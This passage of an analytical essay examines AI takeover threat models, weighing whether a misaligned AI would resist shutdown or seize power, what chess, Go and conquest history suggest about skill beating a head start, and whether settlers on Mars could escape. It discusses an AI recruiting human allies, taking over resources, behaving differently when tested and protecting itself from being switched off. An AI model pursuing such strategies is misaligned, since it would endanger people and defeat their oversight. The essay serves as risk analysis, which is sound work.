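Omohundro argued the opposite in 2008, saying that almost all such systems would protect their goals from modification and their measures of success from corruption. Which view is right depends on what the AI wants. If it wants the tiles in order, it will judge the new rule by the old one, under which the puzzle is still unsolved. It will rewrite the rule only if it wants a high score for its own sake. Even then it might not be harmless. If it wanted to keep getting a high score for as long as possible, it would have a reason to guard the computer that recorded the score, and people who might switch that computer off would be a danger to it.

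Menezes doesn't claim that people would be safe. An AI could be clever enough to threaten them but not clever enough to get round the protections on its goal, so good protections would make it dangerous for longer. He also excludes from his argument AIs that evolve by copying themselves and competing to survive. They would want to persist above all else, and a designed AI might start such a process before it became inert. Commercial competition could have a similar but milder effect, because developers would scrap an AI that did nothing and copy one that kept working.

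### Other interests

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, expects advanced AIs to have their own goals but to be interested mainly in one another, as people are mainly in other people. He also expects most of them to leave for space, where there is far more sunlight and material than on Earth. If he is right, people who stay on Earth may have little to fear. Settlers in space would have more reason to worry, because AIs with no interest in them might still want the land they had settled.

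*If Anyone Builds It* says, "The issue is not malice, but indifference." People took much of the chimpanzees' land without wishing them harm, and an AI could likewise satisfy the motive premise without wanting to pursue anyone. AIs preoccupied with one another might also fight, and settlers could be caught in the fighting or look like people who might build a rival AI.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. He thinks humans have that desire because they evolved as a social species, and he notes that the people who seek power are often not the smartest. An AI has no such ancestry, so in his view it would want to dominate people only if somebody built it that way. Bostrom could accept nearly all of this. He thinks almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so great intelligence is no reason to expect either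 ambition or kindness. He worries instead that an AI would seek power as a means to some other goal.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes this point with a robot that has to fetch the coffee. It can't do that if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though it doesn't want to rule anyone. LeCun replied that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine such a goal without adding others to restrain it, and that the robot would have no further reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He is right about the coffee, but an AI told to increase a company's profits would never finish its job, so it would still have that reason to protect itself.

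## How large a starting advantage greater skill can overcome

Even an AI with a reason to act against people would start with far less than they have, so it would have to overcome their head start. Evidence from board games and wars of conquest suggests how often greater skill is enough to do this. In board games, both the skill and the head start can be measured. Wars of conquest lack those measurements, but they involved losers who had every reason to try their hardest.

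### What a rating gap means

Chess organisations rate players by a method that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so the stronger player expects 1/1.1, or about 0.91 points per game. For a gap of 800 points, 10^(−2) is 0.01, and the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

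A chess player needs a rating of at least 2,500 to become a grandmaster, the game's highest title. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, had a rating of 2,833 in January 2025. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* put the best chess engines above 3,600. At those ratings, an engine should score about 99 per cent of the points against Carlsen.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an ordinary player, asked how many extra pieces he would need to beat the engine Stockfish. He estimated his chance of winning an even game at 1 in 1.3 million, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,450 points under the formula. He thought the real chance was even lower, roughly that of stumbling on a bug in the program. But he could obviously win if Stockfish had only a king and three pawns, so some smaller head start must be enough to cancel the gap.

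### Giving up a knight, a rook or a queen

A strong chess player gives odds by removing some of their own pieces before the game to make it fairer. The best recent evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned chess by playing against itself. Special versions of it play odds games against people on the website Lichess, and grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run them, publishes many of the results. The results below come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and from Kaufman's posts in two forum threads, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). "3 min + 2 s" means the human has three minutes for the whole game and gains two seconds with every move.

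| Leela gives up | Human's time | Human opponents | Leela's share of the points | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 min + 2 s | Fabiano Caruana, then world number 2 | 94% | Kaufman |
| Knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | Hikaru Nakamura | 88% | Kaufman |
| Knight | 60 min + 30 s | Joel Benjamin | 44% | Kaufman |
| Rook | 3 min + 2 s | Nakamura | 68% | Kaufman |
| Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 75% | Leela Chess Zero |
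| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | Players rated from 1,900 to 2,463 | 71% | Leela Chess Zero |
| Queen, for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | Jeffery Xiong | 41% | Leela Chess Zero |
| Queen | 1 min | Players with Lichess one-minute ratings over 3,000 | 81% | Kaufman |

Nakamura lost to a chess engine despite starting with an extra knight, scoring two points out of sixteen. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) pointed out that this score would be an achievement against a top engine in an even game.

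Until recently, grandmasters won such matches. *Leela vs GM David Navara* (2024), a preview on the project's website, mentions four earlier grandmasters who received a knight and won 5–1, 6–3, 4–2 and 4–2. Navara then beat Leela 7–3 in March 2024. That December, Awonder Liang, rated almost the same as Navara, lost 9.5–4.5, according to *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). In the three-minute games of those two matches, Leela's share of the points rose from 25 per cent to 80 per cent. By the Elo formula, that is an improvement of about 430 points in nine months, though the estimate is based on only sixteen games.

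The improvement came from training Leela for this kind of game. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the project used games in which Leela played without one of its knights against a program that imitated strong human players, so Leela could learn which positions such players get wrong. Lenderman, another grandmaster, then lost 14 games to Leela, won 2 and drew 2, although he had fifteen minutes for each game plus ten seconds a move.

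Stockfish has had no such training, so an experiment like titotal's probably underestimates how large a disadvantage skill can overcome. A standard engine assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, so when it starts a queen down, every move seems to lose and it has little reason to prefer the one that would confuse a person. An AI trying to overcome humanity's head start would presumably study people, as the odds versions of Leela effectively have.

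### How much time matters

People do much better when they have time to think. Benjamin, a former US champion whose rating had fallen to 2,473, beat Leela in January 2025 by two wins to one, with five draws. According to VnExpress, he won the first two games by blocking the position with symmetrical pawns, which engines have long handled badly. A head start can sometimes let a player settle for a draw, as Benjamin did later when he twice repeated moves while ahead on the board to protect his match lead.

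Leela spent only about a second on each move, less than the time available, because the project limited it to 20,000 positions. The project raised the limit to 30,000 after the first day, and Leela won one of the remaining five games and drew the other four. Kaufman admits that this could be a coincidence.

In November 2025, players at a chess club in Jerusalem started a rook ahead against Leela and had ninety minutes each. They won five games, drew eight and lost eighteen. Their average rating was 2,166, and the formula converts Leela's 71 per cent score into a performance of 2,321, which is above the 2,300 needed for the title of FIDE Master. The same calculation gives Leela a performance of 2,909 in blitz against the top-50 grandmasters. Its performance was therefore about 600 points lower in the slower games, while the usual difference between the two speeds is about 500.

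No one in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97 per cent. Lichess measures accuracy by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's. Some players lost with accuracies of 90 to 92 per cent.

Based on these games, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, with ninety minutes each, a player rated about 2,400 would break even against Leela if given an extra rook, and a player rated about 2,600 would if given an extra knight. If Leela's rating in even games is about 3,600, the rook is worth roughly 1,200 points and the knight 1,000. The rook raises the expected score of a player rated 2,400 from one point in a thousand games to five hundred. These numbers are rough because engines get their ratings mostly by playing one another.

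By the same estimate, Carlsen could expect to score nearly 80 per cent of the points with an extra knight and plenty of time. Blass (2025), who organised the Jerusalem event, said that October that Leela would lose to top players at knight odds in slow games. He added that Kaufman and others on the project expected it eventually to beat them at rook odds, though he thought most chess players believed this was impossible even at knight odds. Those players have reason to be less confident of this than they were in 2022, but nobody has yet proved them wrong.

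### How a lead runs out

Leela gives up more in the queen-for-knight games, and those games took longer to win. Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2,700, was the only player to come out ahead with three minutes plus one second a move. He scored 20 points to Leela's 14, after a losing record on his first day. In more than 400 games by strong players at that speed, the only other respectable score was Felix Xie's 25–32. Human wins against Leela took more than seventy moves on average.

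A simple model explains much of this. Suppose a human starts with an advantage of H and loses an average of e more per move than the engine. The advantage lasts H/e moves, and the human wins by finishing the game before then. On Kaufman's scale, where the removal of one particular pawn counts as 1, a rook at the start is worth about 4 and a queen about 8. If e is 0.1, a rook's advantage lasts about 40 moves and a queen's about 80. Thinking longer might halve e, and the rook's advantage would then last about 80 moves too.

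In this model, doubling the head start doubles the time it lasts, but against a rival with compounding growth, it would add little more than the time the rival takes to double. Chess is therefore a relatively favourable case for the side that begins ahead, because the opponent's missing rook doesn't grow back.

The less skilled side also does better to keep the game short and simple. In Jerusalem, the winners swapped pieces until little was left except their advantage. Leela's odds versions avoid equal trades because, as Kaufman explains, being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. Moving first also makes a noticeable difference. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (2025), Kaufman gives the Lichess rating needed to break even against Leela at queen odds as 2,767 when Leela moves first and 2,607 when it moves second.

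But greater skill stops helping once the opponent's advantage is large enough. With a king and queen against a lone king, anyone who knows the method can force checkmate within ten moves, even against a perfect player. Leela's comebacks all depend on human mistakes, and with a large enough lead, the human can make every mistake they are likely to make and still win. Chess players can find out roughly how large that lead must be by playing thousands of games, but nobody knows how large it would have to be in a conflict between people and a superintelligence.

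### Handicap stones in Go

Go has smoother handicaps. Players take turns placing stones on a board, trying to surround more territory than their opponent, and a weaker player may place several stones before the game starts. In amateur games, the weaker player traditionally gets one stone for each grade between the two players, usually up to nine.

In January 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked human, after giving him a two-stone head start. KataGo, a free Go program, can play as if its opponent is much weaker. One commenter on titotal's experiment says that KataGo, running on a home computer, can give the best players three or four stones and have an even game. This is an impression rather than a match result, and the number of stones probably depends on how long the humans have to think.

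A Go game is long and has fights all over the board, so the better player can win back the handicap a little at a time. This makes Go a better model of a large, slow conflict than chess, where one blunder can end the game. As in chess, though, a large enough handicap can outweigh greater skill. A program can give the best humans a few extra stones at the start and still win, but nine would be more than enough for any professional to beat it.

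### Strong players with blind spots

Elo's formula treats skill as one number. This works fairly well for games between people, but a program can be far better than any human overall and still have a weakness that a poor player can exploit.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a program purely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The trained program plays Go badly by ordinary standards. It lets KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it, and KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late. This "cyclic" attack worked even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs with it.

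KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of such attacks to its training. But *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes new versions that still worked. One adversary won 65 per cent of its games against a KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move. The developer added more examples in February 2024. Another adversary, which builds a bigger, oblong ring, then won 56 per cent of its games against a retrained KataGo that examined 65,536 positions per move. The training made the attack harder but didn't remove the weakness. People easily handle these positions correctly, so KataGo doesn't fail simply because they are difficult.

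An AI that was superhuman in general might therefore have blind spots too, and its opponents could exploit them without matching its general ability. But they would have to find a blind spot in time. The researchers could train their adversary against a copy of KataGo that didn't adapt, and Xiong could lose all day and try again the next morning, whereas people attacked by a misaligned superintelligence might get only one attempt.

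A head start in time could help because developers can test a copy of an AI repeatedly before they release it. But they would also need the AI to behave in the test as it would later. KataGo, a Go-playing program, has no reason to behave differently during a test, but a superintelligence might.

### Why the world is not a board game

Chess players take turns, but a faster AI would not have to wait for its opponents, and those opponents could do things that chess forbids. In the discussion of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, one commenter notes that a losing player can't usefully tip over the board, at least without also overpowering the judges. Another says it is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile" heading for your data centre at 800 kilometres an hour. Without rules, the cleverer side has more options, but the better-armed side can also end the contest quickly.

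Both chess players can also see every piece and know that the game has started. In the takeover that Bostrom imagines, people don't learn of it until the end. But people could hide things too, such as which computers they had disconnected and which messages they were reading. No chess handicap can be set to match such secrecy, because the value of a secret depends on what the other side fails to suspect.

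Finally, the rules of chess guarantee a player's starting pieces and ensure that they obey, but humanity's factories, armies and power stations might not obey humans. In shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, a captured piece changes sides, which makes a lead much less secure. Suppose humans start with 100 units of some resource and an AI with 10. The AI would have to destroy 90 units to draw level, but it would only have to take over 45, since both sides would then have 55. Conquerors have often won by taking over their opponents' resources.

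### Small armies and large empires

In the few decades around 1520, small groups of Europeans defeated much larger opponents three times. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, discussed these victories in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020).

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and his forces took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in August 1521. In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, even though Atahualpa had tens of thousands of soldiers camped nearby. Pizarro entered the Inca capital, Cuzco, a year later. Afonso de Albuquerque set out to control trade in the Indian Ocean for Portugal, a small country on the far side of Africa. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, according to Kokotajlo, and more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro, but his enemies still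 often outnumbered him.

Kokotajlo dates the completion of Albuquerque's plan to 1513, which slightly overstates Albuquerque's progress. He had taken Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, but his attack on Aden failed in 1513 and he didn't secure Hormuz until 1515. Even so, he took control of important ports thousands of miles from Portugal within about five years.

Kokotajlo argued that an AI would not need more power than the rest of the world combined to take it over. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave after reading more history, he said his overall opinion had not changed and called the opposing view a simplistic model of military conflict. The conquests are evidence against that model. Cortés and Pizarro had very little power compared with the empires they attacked, and each began by getting close to the emperor and seizing him rather than fighting his whole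 army.

But Kokotajlo chose three commanders who succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez, who had much the same weapons and experience as Cortés, led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida. Only four people from the expedition reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto brought about 600 men to the same region in 1539, found no empire to seize, and died there. So a small force with better technology could conquer millions of people, but it could also fail. Kokotajlo himself says that he is not a historian and that the cases don't prove anything about AI.

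### Disease and allies

His critics attribute much of the Spanish success to disease. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520, a few months after the Aztecs drove Cortés out and killed hundreds of his men. It killed the new emperor and a large part of the population before Cortés returned. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed Atahualpa's father a few years before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons then fought a civil war over the succession.

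Disease doesn't explain Albuquerque's victories, since people around the Indian Ocean had lived with smallpox for centuries. But disease makes the two American cases much weaker evidence about skill, because Cortés didn't plan the epidemic and couldn't have caused it by being cleverer. An AI might create a disease deliberately, and Kokotajlo's critics are right to treat that as a separate danger rather than an example of superior strategy.

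Local allies matter even more for the comparison. About 900 Spaniards besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521, along with tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala, Texcoco and other cities that wanted to be rid of Aztec rule. The historian Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that traditional accounts leave out these allies, who made up most of the army, and credit the victory to a handful of exceptional Europeans. The conquerors wrote many of the early accounts. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire*, a student history paper, that they presented the conquest as a just war and wrote about the local people as if they were children.

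This is a serious objection to the idea that 500 soldiers overcame an empire. But Cortés still had to persuade tens of thousands of people to fight alongside the Spaniards, and he did so without speaking their languages. He relied on interpreters, above all a woman called Malintzin, and on existing grievances. The Aztecs started with far more resources than he did, but many of those resources were cities that paid tribute unwillingly.

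An AI would also face a divided humanity. Some governments, companies and individuals would accept its help against their rivals, particularly if they didn't realise it had plans of its own. The Tlaxcalans had reasonable motives for helping Cortés against the Aztecs and received privileges afterwards, but they ended up as subjects of Spain. Humanity's head start in resources would help most if nearly everyone were on the same side, which has rarely happened.

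The conquests are weaker evidence about intelligence. The Spaniards were no cleverer than the Aztecs, but they had steel, horses, guns and ocean-going ships, and they knew from earlier conquests in the Caribbean what they were trying to do. A superintelligence might have a much larger advantage of this kind, but at first it would have no army of its own.

### People who held out

Spain's quick victories over the two emperors didn't give it control of everyone nearby. An Inca government survived in the mountains at Vilcabamba until 1572, forty years after the Spanish captured Atahualpa. The Itza Maya, in what is now Guatemala, kept their island capital until 1697, 176 years after Tenochtitlan fell.

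The Mapuche of southern Chile held out longest. Spanish settlers began founding towns in their territory in 1550. In 1553 the Mapuche killed the governor, Pedro de Valdivia, and after an uprising in 1598 they drove the settlers out of most of the land south of the Biobío river. Spain recognised the river as a frontier in 1641. Chile's army did not complete the occupation until 1883, and by then it had railways and modern rifles.

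The Mapuche had no emperor to capture and no capital whose loss would end the war. They also learned quickly from the invaders, and within a few decades they rode horses well enough to fight Spanish cavalry. Their long pikes helped them stop its charges. Spain kept some of its technological advantages, but it lost enough of them that conquering the rest of the territory no longer seemed worth the effort.

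In much of Africa, disease protected the inhabitants from European conquest. Europeans had ships and guns and held coastal forts for centuries, but malaria and yellow fever killed so many of them that they conquered little of the tropical interior before the late nineteenth century. By then they had quinine, steamships and machine guns.

These cases offer more hope than those of Cortés and Pizarro to people who would settle for a long delay. The Mapuche held out for more than three centuries, but against opponents who thought at the same speed and whose best inventions they could copy. People could not learn to use a superintelligence's inventions as easily as the Mapuche learned to ride horses, unless they had their own AI systems to explain those inventions.

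## How quickly an AI could reach people on other worlds

Spanish soldiers could walk to the Mapuche frontier. Settlers on Mars would be much further from a hostile AI on Earth, but it could still send signals to their computers, use machines already on Mars, or build new machines and send them there. Signals take minutes to reach Mars and ships take months, so the settlers' safety would depend heavily on which machines they had brought with them.

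### Signals

A signal's delay is the distance it travels divided by the speed of light. Mars is between about 55 and 401 million kilometres from Earth, and New Space Economy's *How Far Away Is Mars?* gives the one-way delay as 3 to 22 minutes. About every 26 months, the Sun also comes between the two planets and disrupts signals that pass too close to it. The NASA study *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions* estimates that the link would fail for an average of about 12 days if signals had to stay two degrees away from the Sun, and about 20 days for three degrees. A relay satellite well ahead of Earth on the same orbit could avoid this outage, but the detour would add about five minutes to the delay.

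These delays make it almost impossible to steer a machine on Mars from Earth during delicate work. The operator has to see what the machine has done before correcting it, so each correction takes twice the one-way delay. At 22 minutes each way, that allows about 33 corrections a day. A person picking up an egg probably makes that many in a few seconds. An AI that thought ten thousand times faster than people would do no better, because it would spend nearly the whole day waiting for signals.

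Software running on Mars doesn't have this problem. When NASA's Curiosity rover landed in 2012, its signals took over 13 minutes to reach Earth, according to ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time*. The descent took about seven minutes, so the rover had been on the ground for more than six minutes when engineers heard that it had entered the atmosphere. Its own computer had done all the steering. A hostile AI could likewise send a copy of itself to Mars and let the copy act alone.

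Sending the copy would take longer than the signal delay alone. If the AI fills a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, the transfer would take about 23 days at 4 million bits a second, a good rate for data from today's Mars orbiters. A laser link carrying a billion bits a second would take just over two hours. Settlers might notice three weeks of unexplained traffic but could easily miss two hours of it among their films and software updates.

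The copy would also need a computer powerful enough to run it. If the settlement's only computers were simple ones that controlled its pumps and airlocks, a superintelligence could not run there. But it might not need to, because it could do harm by sending a small malicious program to open a valve. Settlers could inspect incoming transmissions or switch off the antennas, but neither would protect them from a threat that arrived another way.

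### Machines already on Mars

Nobody lives on Mars in late 2026, and the few rovers and orbiters there could do very little harm. SpaceX hopes to settle people there using its Starship rocket, which reached orbit for the first time on 28 September. According to WFIT's *SpaceX's Starship launches on first orbital mission from Texas* (2026), one of the spacecraft's six engines failed on the way up, and the company cut the planned ten-hour flight to three hours. On the next flight, in mid-November, SpaceX lost the booster but caught the spacecraft with the arms of its launch tower (Dinner, *Relive Starship’s historic Flight 15 with our best photos from launch*, 2026).

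A Starship bound for Mars would also have to refuel in orbit from other Starships. By mid-October, SpaceX had moved propellant only between tanks inside a single ship, according to *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (Jones, 2026). Analysts disagreed about whether Mars was still the company's goal.

Robots will probably reach Mars before people do. In March 2025 Musk said that Starship would leave for Mars at the end of 2026 carrying Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. In June 2026, Space Daily's *Five uncrewed Starship rockets are projected to launch toward Mars* (2026) still described a fleet of five for the launch window that opened in November. This was very optimistic for a ship that had not yet reached orbit, and Musk had already shifted SpaceX's focus to the Moon.

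NASA's lunar plans are further along. Astronauts will practise docking with Starship in Earth orbit in 2027 and may land on the Moon as early as 2028, according to Boston 25 News' *SpaceX aims for first double catch of Starship*.

Much of the AI hardware that companies want to put in space would stay close to Earth. La Voce di Venezia's *Starmind* reports that the US Federal Communications Commission has approved up to a million satellites for Starmind, SpaceX's planned network of orbiting data centres. Each satellite would have about 250 kilowatts of power, so a million would have about 250 gigawatts, half of what Musk told Patel the United States uses on average. He also predicted that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within three years. SpaceX hopes to launch the first satellites in mid-2027. It has until November 2040 to finish the network, according to ETN's *Muskin hullussa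 visiossa AI-datakeskukset kommunikoivat 10 terabitin laserlinkeillä*.

An AI running on these satellites would be only 500 to 1,000 kilometres up, so it would not be meaningfully closer to Mars. It would be harder to switch off by hand, but it would still depend on Earth for replacement satellites. The rockets matter more, because they could also carry machines to Mars. SpaceX's vice president of launch talks of working up from ten launches to 100,000, and a fleet capable of even a small fraction of that could carry a great many machines there.

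The settlers would probably take AI with them in any case. NASA expects crews on Mars to handle equipment failures and medical emergencies with minimal support from Earth. A settler having a heart attack can't wait 44 minutes for an answer, or 12 days if the Sun is in the way. A city of a million would have its own surgeons and pump engineers, but the first few dozen settlers could not include every kind of expert. An AI running on site could provide the expertise they lacked.

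The most likely way for a dangerous AI to reach Mars early is in the settlers' own cargo. If the AI in their clinic came from the same company as a misaligned one on Earth, it might well have the same faults, and shutting off the antennas would not remove the clinic's AI. The settlers could lower this risk by using older, weaker systems that people had tested for years. They would then have to keep using them even when Earth offered something better, and even after one misdiagnosed a child.

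### An industry that runs without people

If the settlers avoided all this, an AI would have to send machines of its own. It could do so early if people helped. A rocket company might launch a ship the AI had designed if the flight looked like an ordinary supply mission, and the AI would then need no factories of its own. But as long as the AI depended on human workers, they could cut off its electricity or refuse to launch the next ship. If it killed everyone on Earth too soon, the power stations would stop and so would the AI. To act openly, it would need mines, power stations, chip factories and robots that could maintain and copy one another.

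In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), the research organisation Forethought examined how quickly such an industry could grow. It expects AI to begin by directing human workers, who would produce much more with better instructions. Robots would then replace the workers, and the robot factories could double about once a year with existing physical technology. Very small machines that build things atom by atom might eventually double much faster. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week.

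*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar figure for robot factories using US government data. The data list what each of 402 industries buys from the others, so they show roughly how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to make more steel, electricity and machinery. Today's economy consumes about four fifths of its output, partly because extra factories would have no workers. If robots did the work, the economy could put nearly all its output into growth. Binder calculates that it would double about once a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. He assumes no new inventions.

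Growth would start more slowly, because few of the robots exist yet. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. People would have strong reasons to pay for this growth themselves. If a robot costs $30,000 and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour, it earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working day and night. An AI that wanted an industry that could run without people might therefore only have to wait for people to build it.

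The main objection is that real factories depend on some parts that are hard to make quickly. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Even if robot makers bought the world's entire supply of reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, they could make only about 500,000 humanoids a year. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. If demand rose sharply at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million if things went well.

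Those numbers conflict with Binder's less than they seem to. He also expects the first few years to be slow, with robot production reaching tens of millions within several years. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out the possibility of robots building more robots. Their bottlenecks are therefore better evidence of how late the yearly doubling would start than of how fast it would go.

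Opening new mines could cause a longer delay. Finding and studying a deposit commonly takes more than ten years, and building the mine takes two or three more. An AI could open many mines at once, so the whole economy could still double more often than once every three years. If its robots doubled every year, it would have eight times as many after three years and could start eight times as many mines. But it would have to start them long before it needed the ore, and at first it would have to rely on the mines that people had already dug. Binder replies that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its cost would slow growth only a little.

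### From Earth to Mars

Once a ship was ready, it would usually have to wait for the planets. In NASA JPL's *Let's Go to Mars! Calculating Launch Windows*, students work out why. The cheapest route is half of an ellipse that touches Earth's orbit at one end and Mars's at the other. Measured in Earth's distance from the Sun, Mars's distance is 1.52, so half the length of the ellipse is (1 + 1.52)/2, or 1.26. By Kepler's third law, a full trip round the ellipse takes

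1.26^1.5 ≈ 1.41 years ≈ 517 days

so the outward half takes about 259 days. In that time Mars moves 136 degrees round the Sun. The ship arrives 180 degrees from where it started, so it has to leave when Mars is 44 degrees ahead of Earth. Earth gains on Mars by about 0.46 degrees a day, which brings the planets back to that position every 780 days, or about 26 months.

Real missions vary the route. McBrayer and colleagues give 180 to 360 days for the trip, with rare opportunities to do it in 120.

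The time an AI would need to reach Mars is therefore the time it spends building, waiting for a launch window, and travelling. If it starts with a thousandth of the industry it needs to work without people, its industry must double ten times, since 2^10 is 1,024. In the fast case below, its industry doubles every week and a launch window is open when the ship is ready. In the slow case, its industry doubles every year and the ship just misses a window.

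| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 10 weeks | 10 years |
| Waiting for a window | None | 2 years |
| Journey | 6 months | 1 year |
| Total | About 8 months | 13 years |

The distance to Mars accounts for at most three years of either total. If the AI were ready at a random time, the average wait for a launch window would be about a year. In the slow case, nearly all of the settlers' safety comes from the time it takes to build an industry, and people hiding on Earth would benefit from much of that delay too. An AI that used a rocket people had already built could skip the building stage.

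An AI with plenty of energy also wouldn't have to take the lowest-energy route. Mars is about 225 million kilometres away on average. A ship that averaged 100 kilometres a second would cover that distance in 26 days and could leave at any time. No existing rocket can carry a large load at anything near that speed, but a superintelligence should be good at solving this kind of engineering problem.

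Thirteen years would still be useful to people already established on Mars. They could build defences, and they would see the ship coming for months, whereas a signal gives no warning. But settlers living in pressurised buildings could not survive many impacts. An object that took the slow route to Mars and didn't brake would hit the ground at more than five kilometres a second, with nearly four times the energy of its own weight in TNT. The AI would need far more machines to take over the settlement intact than to destroy it.

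### Whether a settlement could hide

Settlers might try to hide, but their main difficulty would be heat. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and on Mars that heat can escape only by warming the ground and air or radiating into space.

Suppose a million settlers use 10 kilowatts each, roughly what an American uses in all forms of energy. Together they give off 10 gigawatts of heat. Martian ground at a typical minus 63 degrees Celsius radiates about 110 watts per square metre. If the city covers 100 square kilometres, this heat adds another 100 watts per square metre, which would make the city about 40 degrees warmer than its surroundings. The infrared camera on NASA's Mars Odyssey, which reached Mars in 2001, can pick out patches of ground 100 metres across, and the city would fill 10,000 of them.

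The settlers could spread the heat over 10,000 square kilometres, which would warm the ground by only about half a degree. That would be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between rock and dust, but they would have to lay pipes across an area the size of Lebanon without leaving tracks. Solar power would add no heat, since the panels would use sunlight that warms Mars anyway, but a city this size would need more than 300 square kilometres of panels, which a camera could easily see.

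A hundred people could hide much more easily. They would give off only a megawatt of heat, and spreading it over a single square kilometre could keep the warming to the same half a degree. But a settlement that small would slowly run out of spare parts, and one big enough to be self-sufficient would be hard to hide. Even the small settlement would have to keep its launch secret.

Deep space is much colder than Mars, so a warm ship there would stand out more against its background, but the AI would have to search the whole sky for it. The asteroid belt has about a million objects more than a kilometre across, and people could live inside one of them. An AI with a few telescopes might take a very long time to check them all, but one whose machines doubled in number every year could send a probe to each after about 20 years.

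### Fleeing the solar system

People who could neither fight nor hide might try to keep moving. Suppose they leave at speed u, and a pursuer leaves T years later at a higher speed v. When the pursuer sets off, the fugitives are a distance uT ahead. It closes the gap at v − u, so it catches them after

t = uT / (v − u)

Measuring speeds as fractions of the speed of light, c, and times by clocks on Earth gives these results:

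| Fugitives' speed | Their lead | Pursuer's speed | Length of the chase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 100 years | 0.5c | 25 years |
| 0.1c | 100 years | 0.99c | 11 years |
| 0.5c | 100 years | 0.99c | 102 years |
| 0.99c | 10 years | 0.999c | 1,100 years |

Nothing can travel faster than light, so this is one of the few areas where physics limits what a wider capability gap can achieve. If fugitives travel at 0.99c, a pursuer can go only about 1 per cent faster. If they also have a ten-year lead, a pursuer travelling at almost exactly the speed of light would need about 990 years to catch them. A ten-year lead can therefore last longer than a hundred-year lead held by slower fugitives.

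But fugitives could hardly reach such speeds without a superintelligence's technology. A 1,000-tonne ship at 0.99c has as much kinetic energy as the whole world uses in about 900 years. At 0.1c it has as much as the world uses in about nine months, still far more than people can now give a spacecraft. Voyager 1, which is leaving the solar system at 17 kilometres a second, would take more than 70,000 years to travel as far as the nearest star. If people fled at Voyager's speed with a hundred-year lead, a pursuer at 0.01c would catch them in seven months.

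In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated how fast a civilisation or an AI could spread to other galaxies. They wanted to sharpen the puzzle of why astronomers see no aliens. In their scheme, machines mine Mercury and turn it into solar collectors, which orbit the Sun and power more mining. The mining speeds up as collectors are added, so although the whole process takes about 31 years, the machines take apart most of the planet in the last few. The collectors then power launchers that fire small self-copying probes at other galaxies. Firing them all would take about as much energy as the Sun gives out in six hours.

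Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that the probes could eventually reach about 116 million galaxies at 0.5c and about 4 billion at 0.99c. An AI that could do this could certainly send probes to nearby stars. If people left at 0.1c on the day it started on Mercury, they would be 3.1 light-years away when it finished, still short of the nearest star. A probe launched then at 0.5c would catch them in about eight years.

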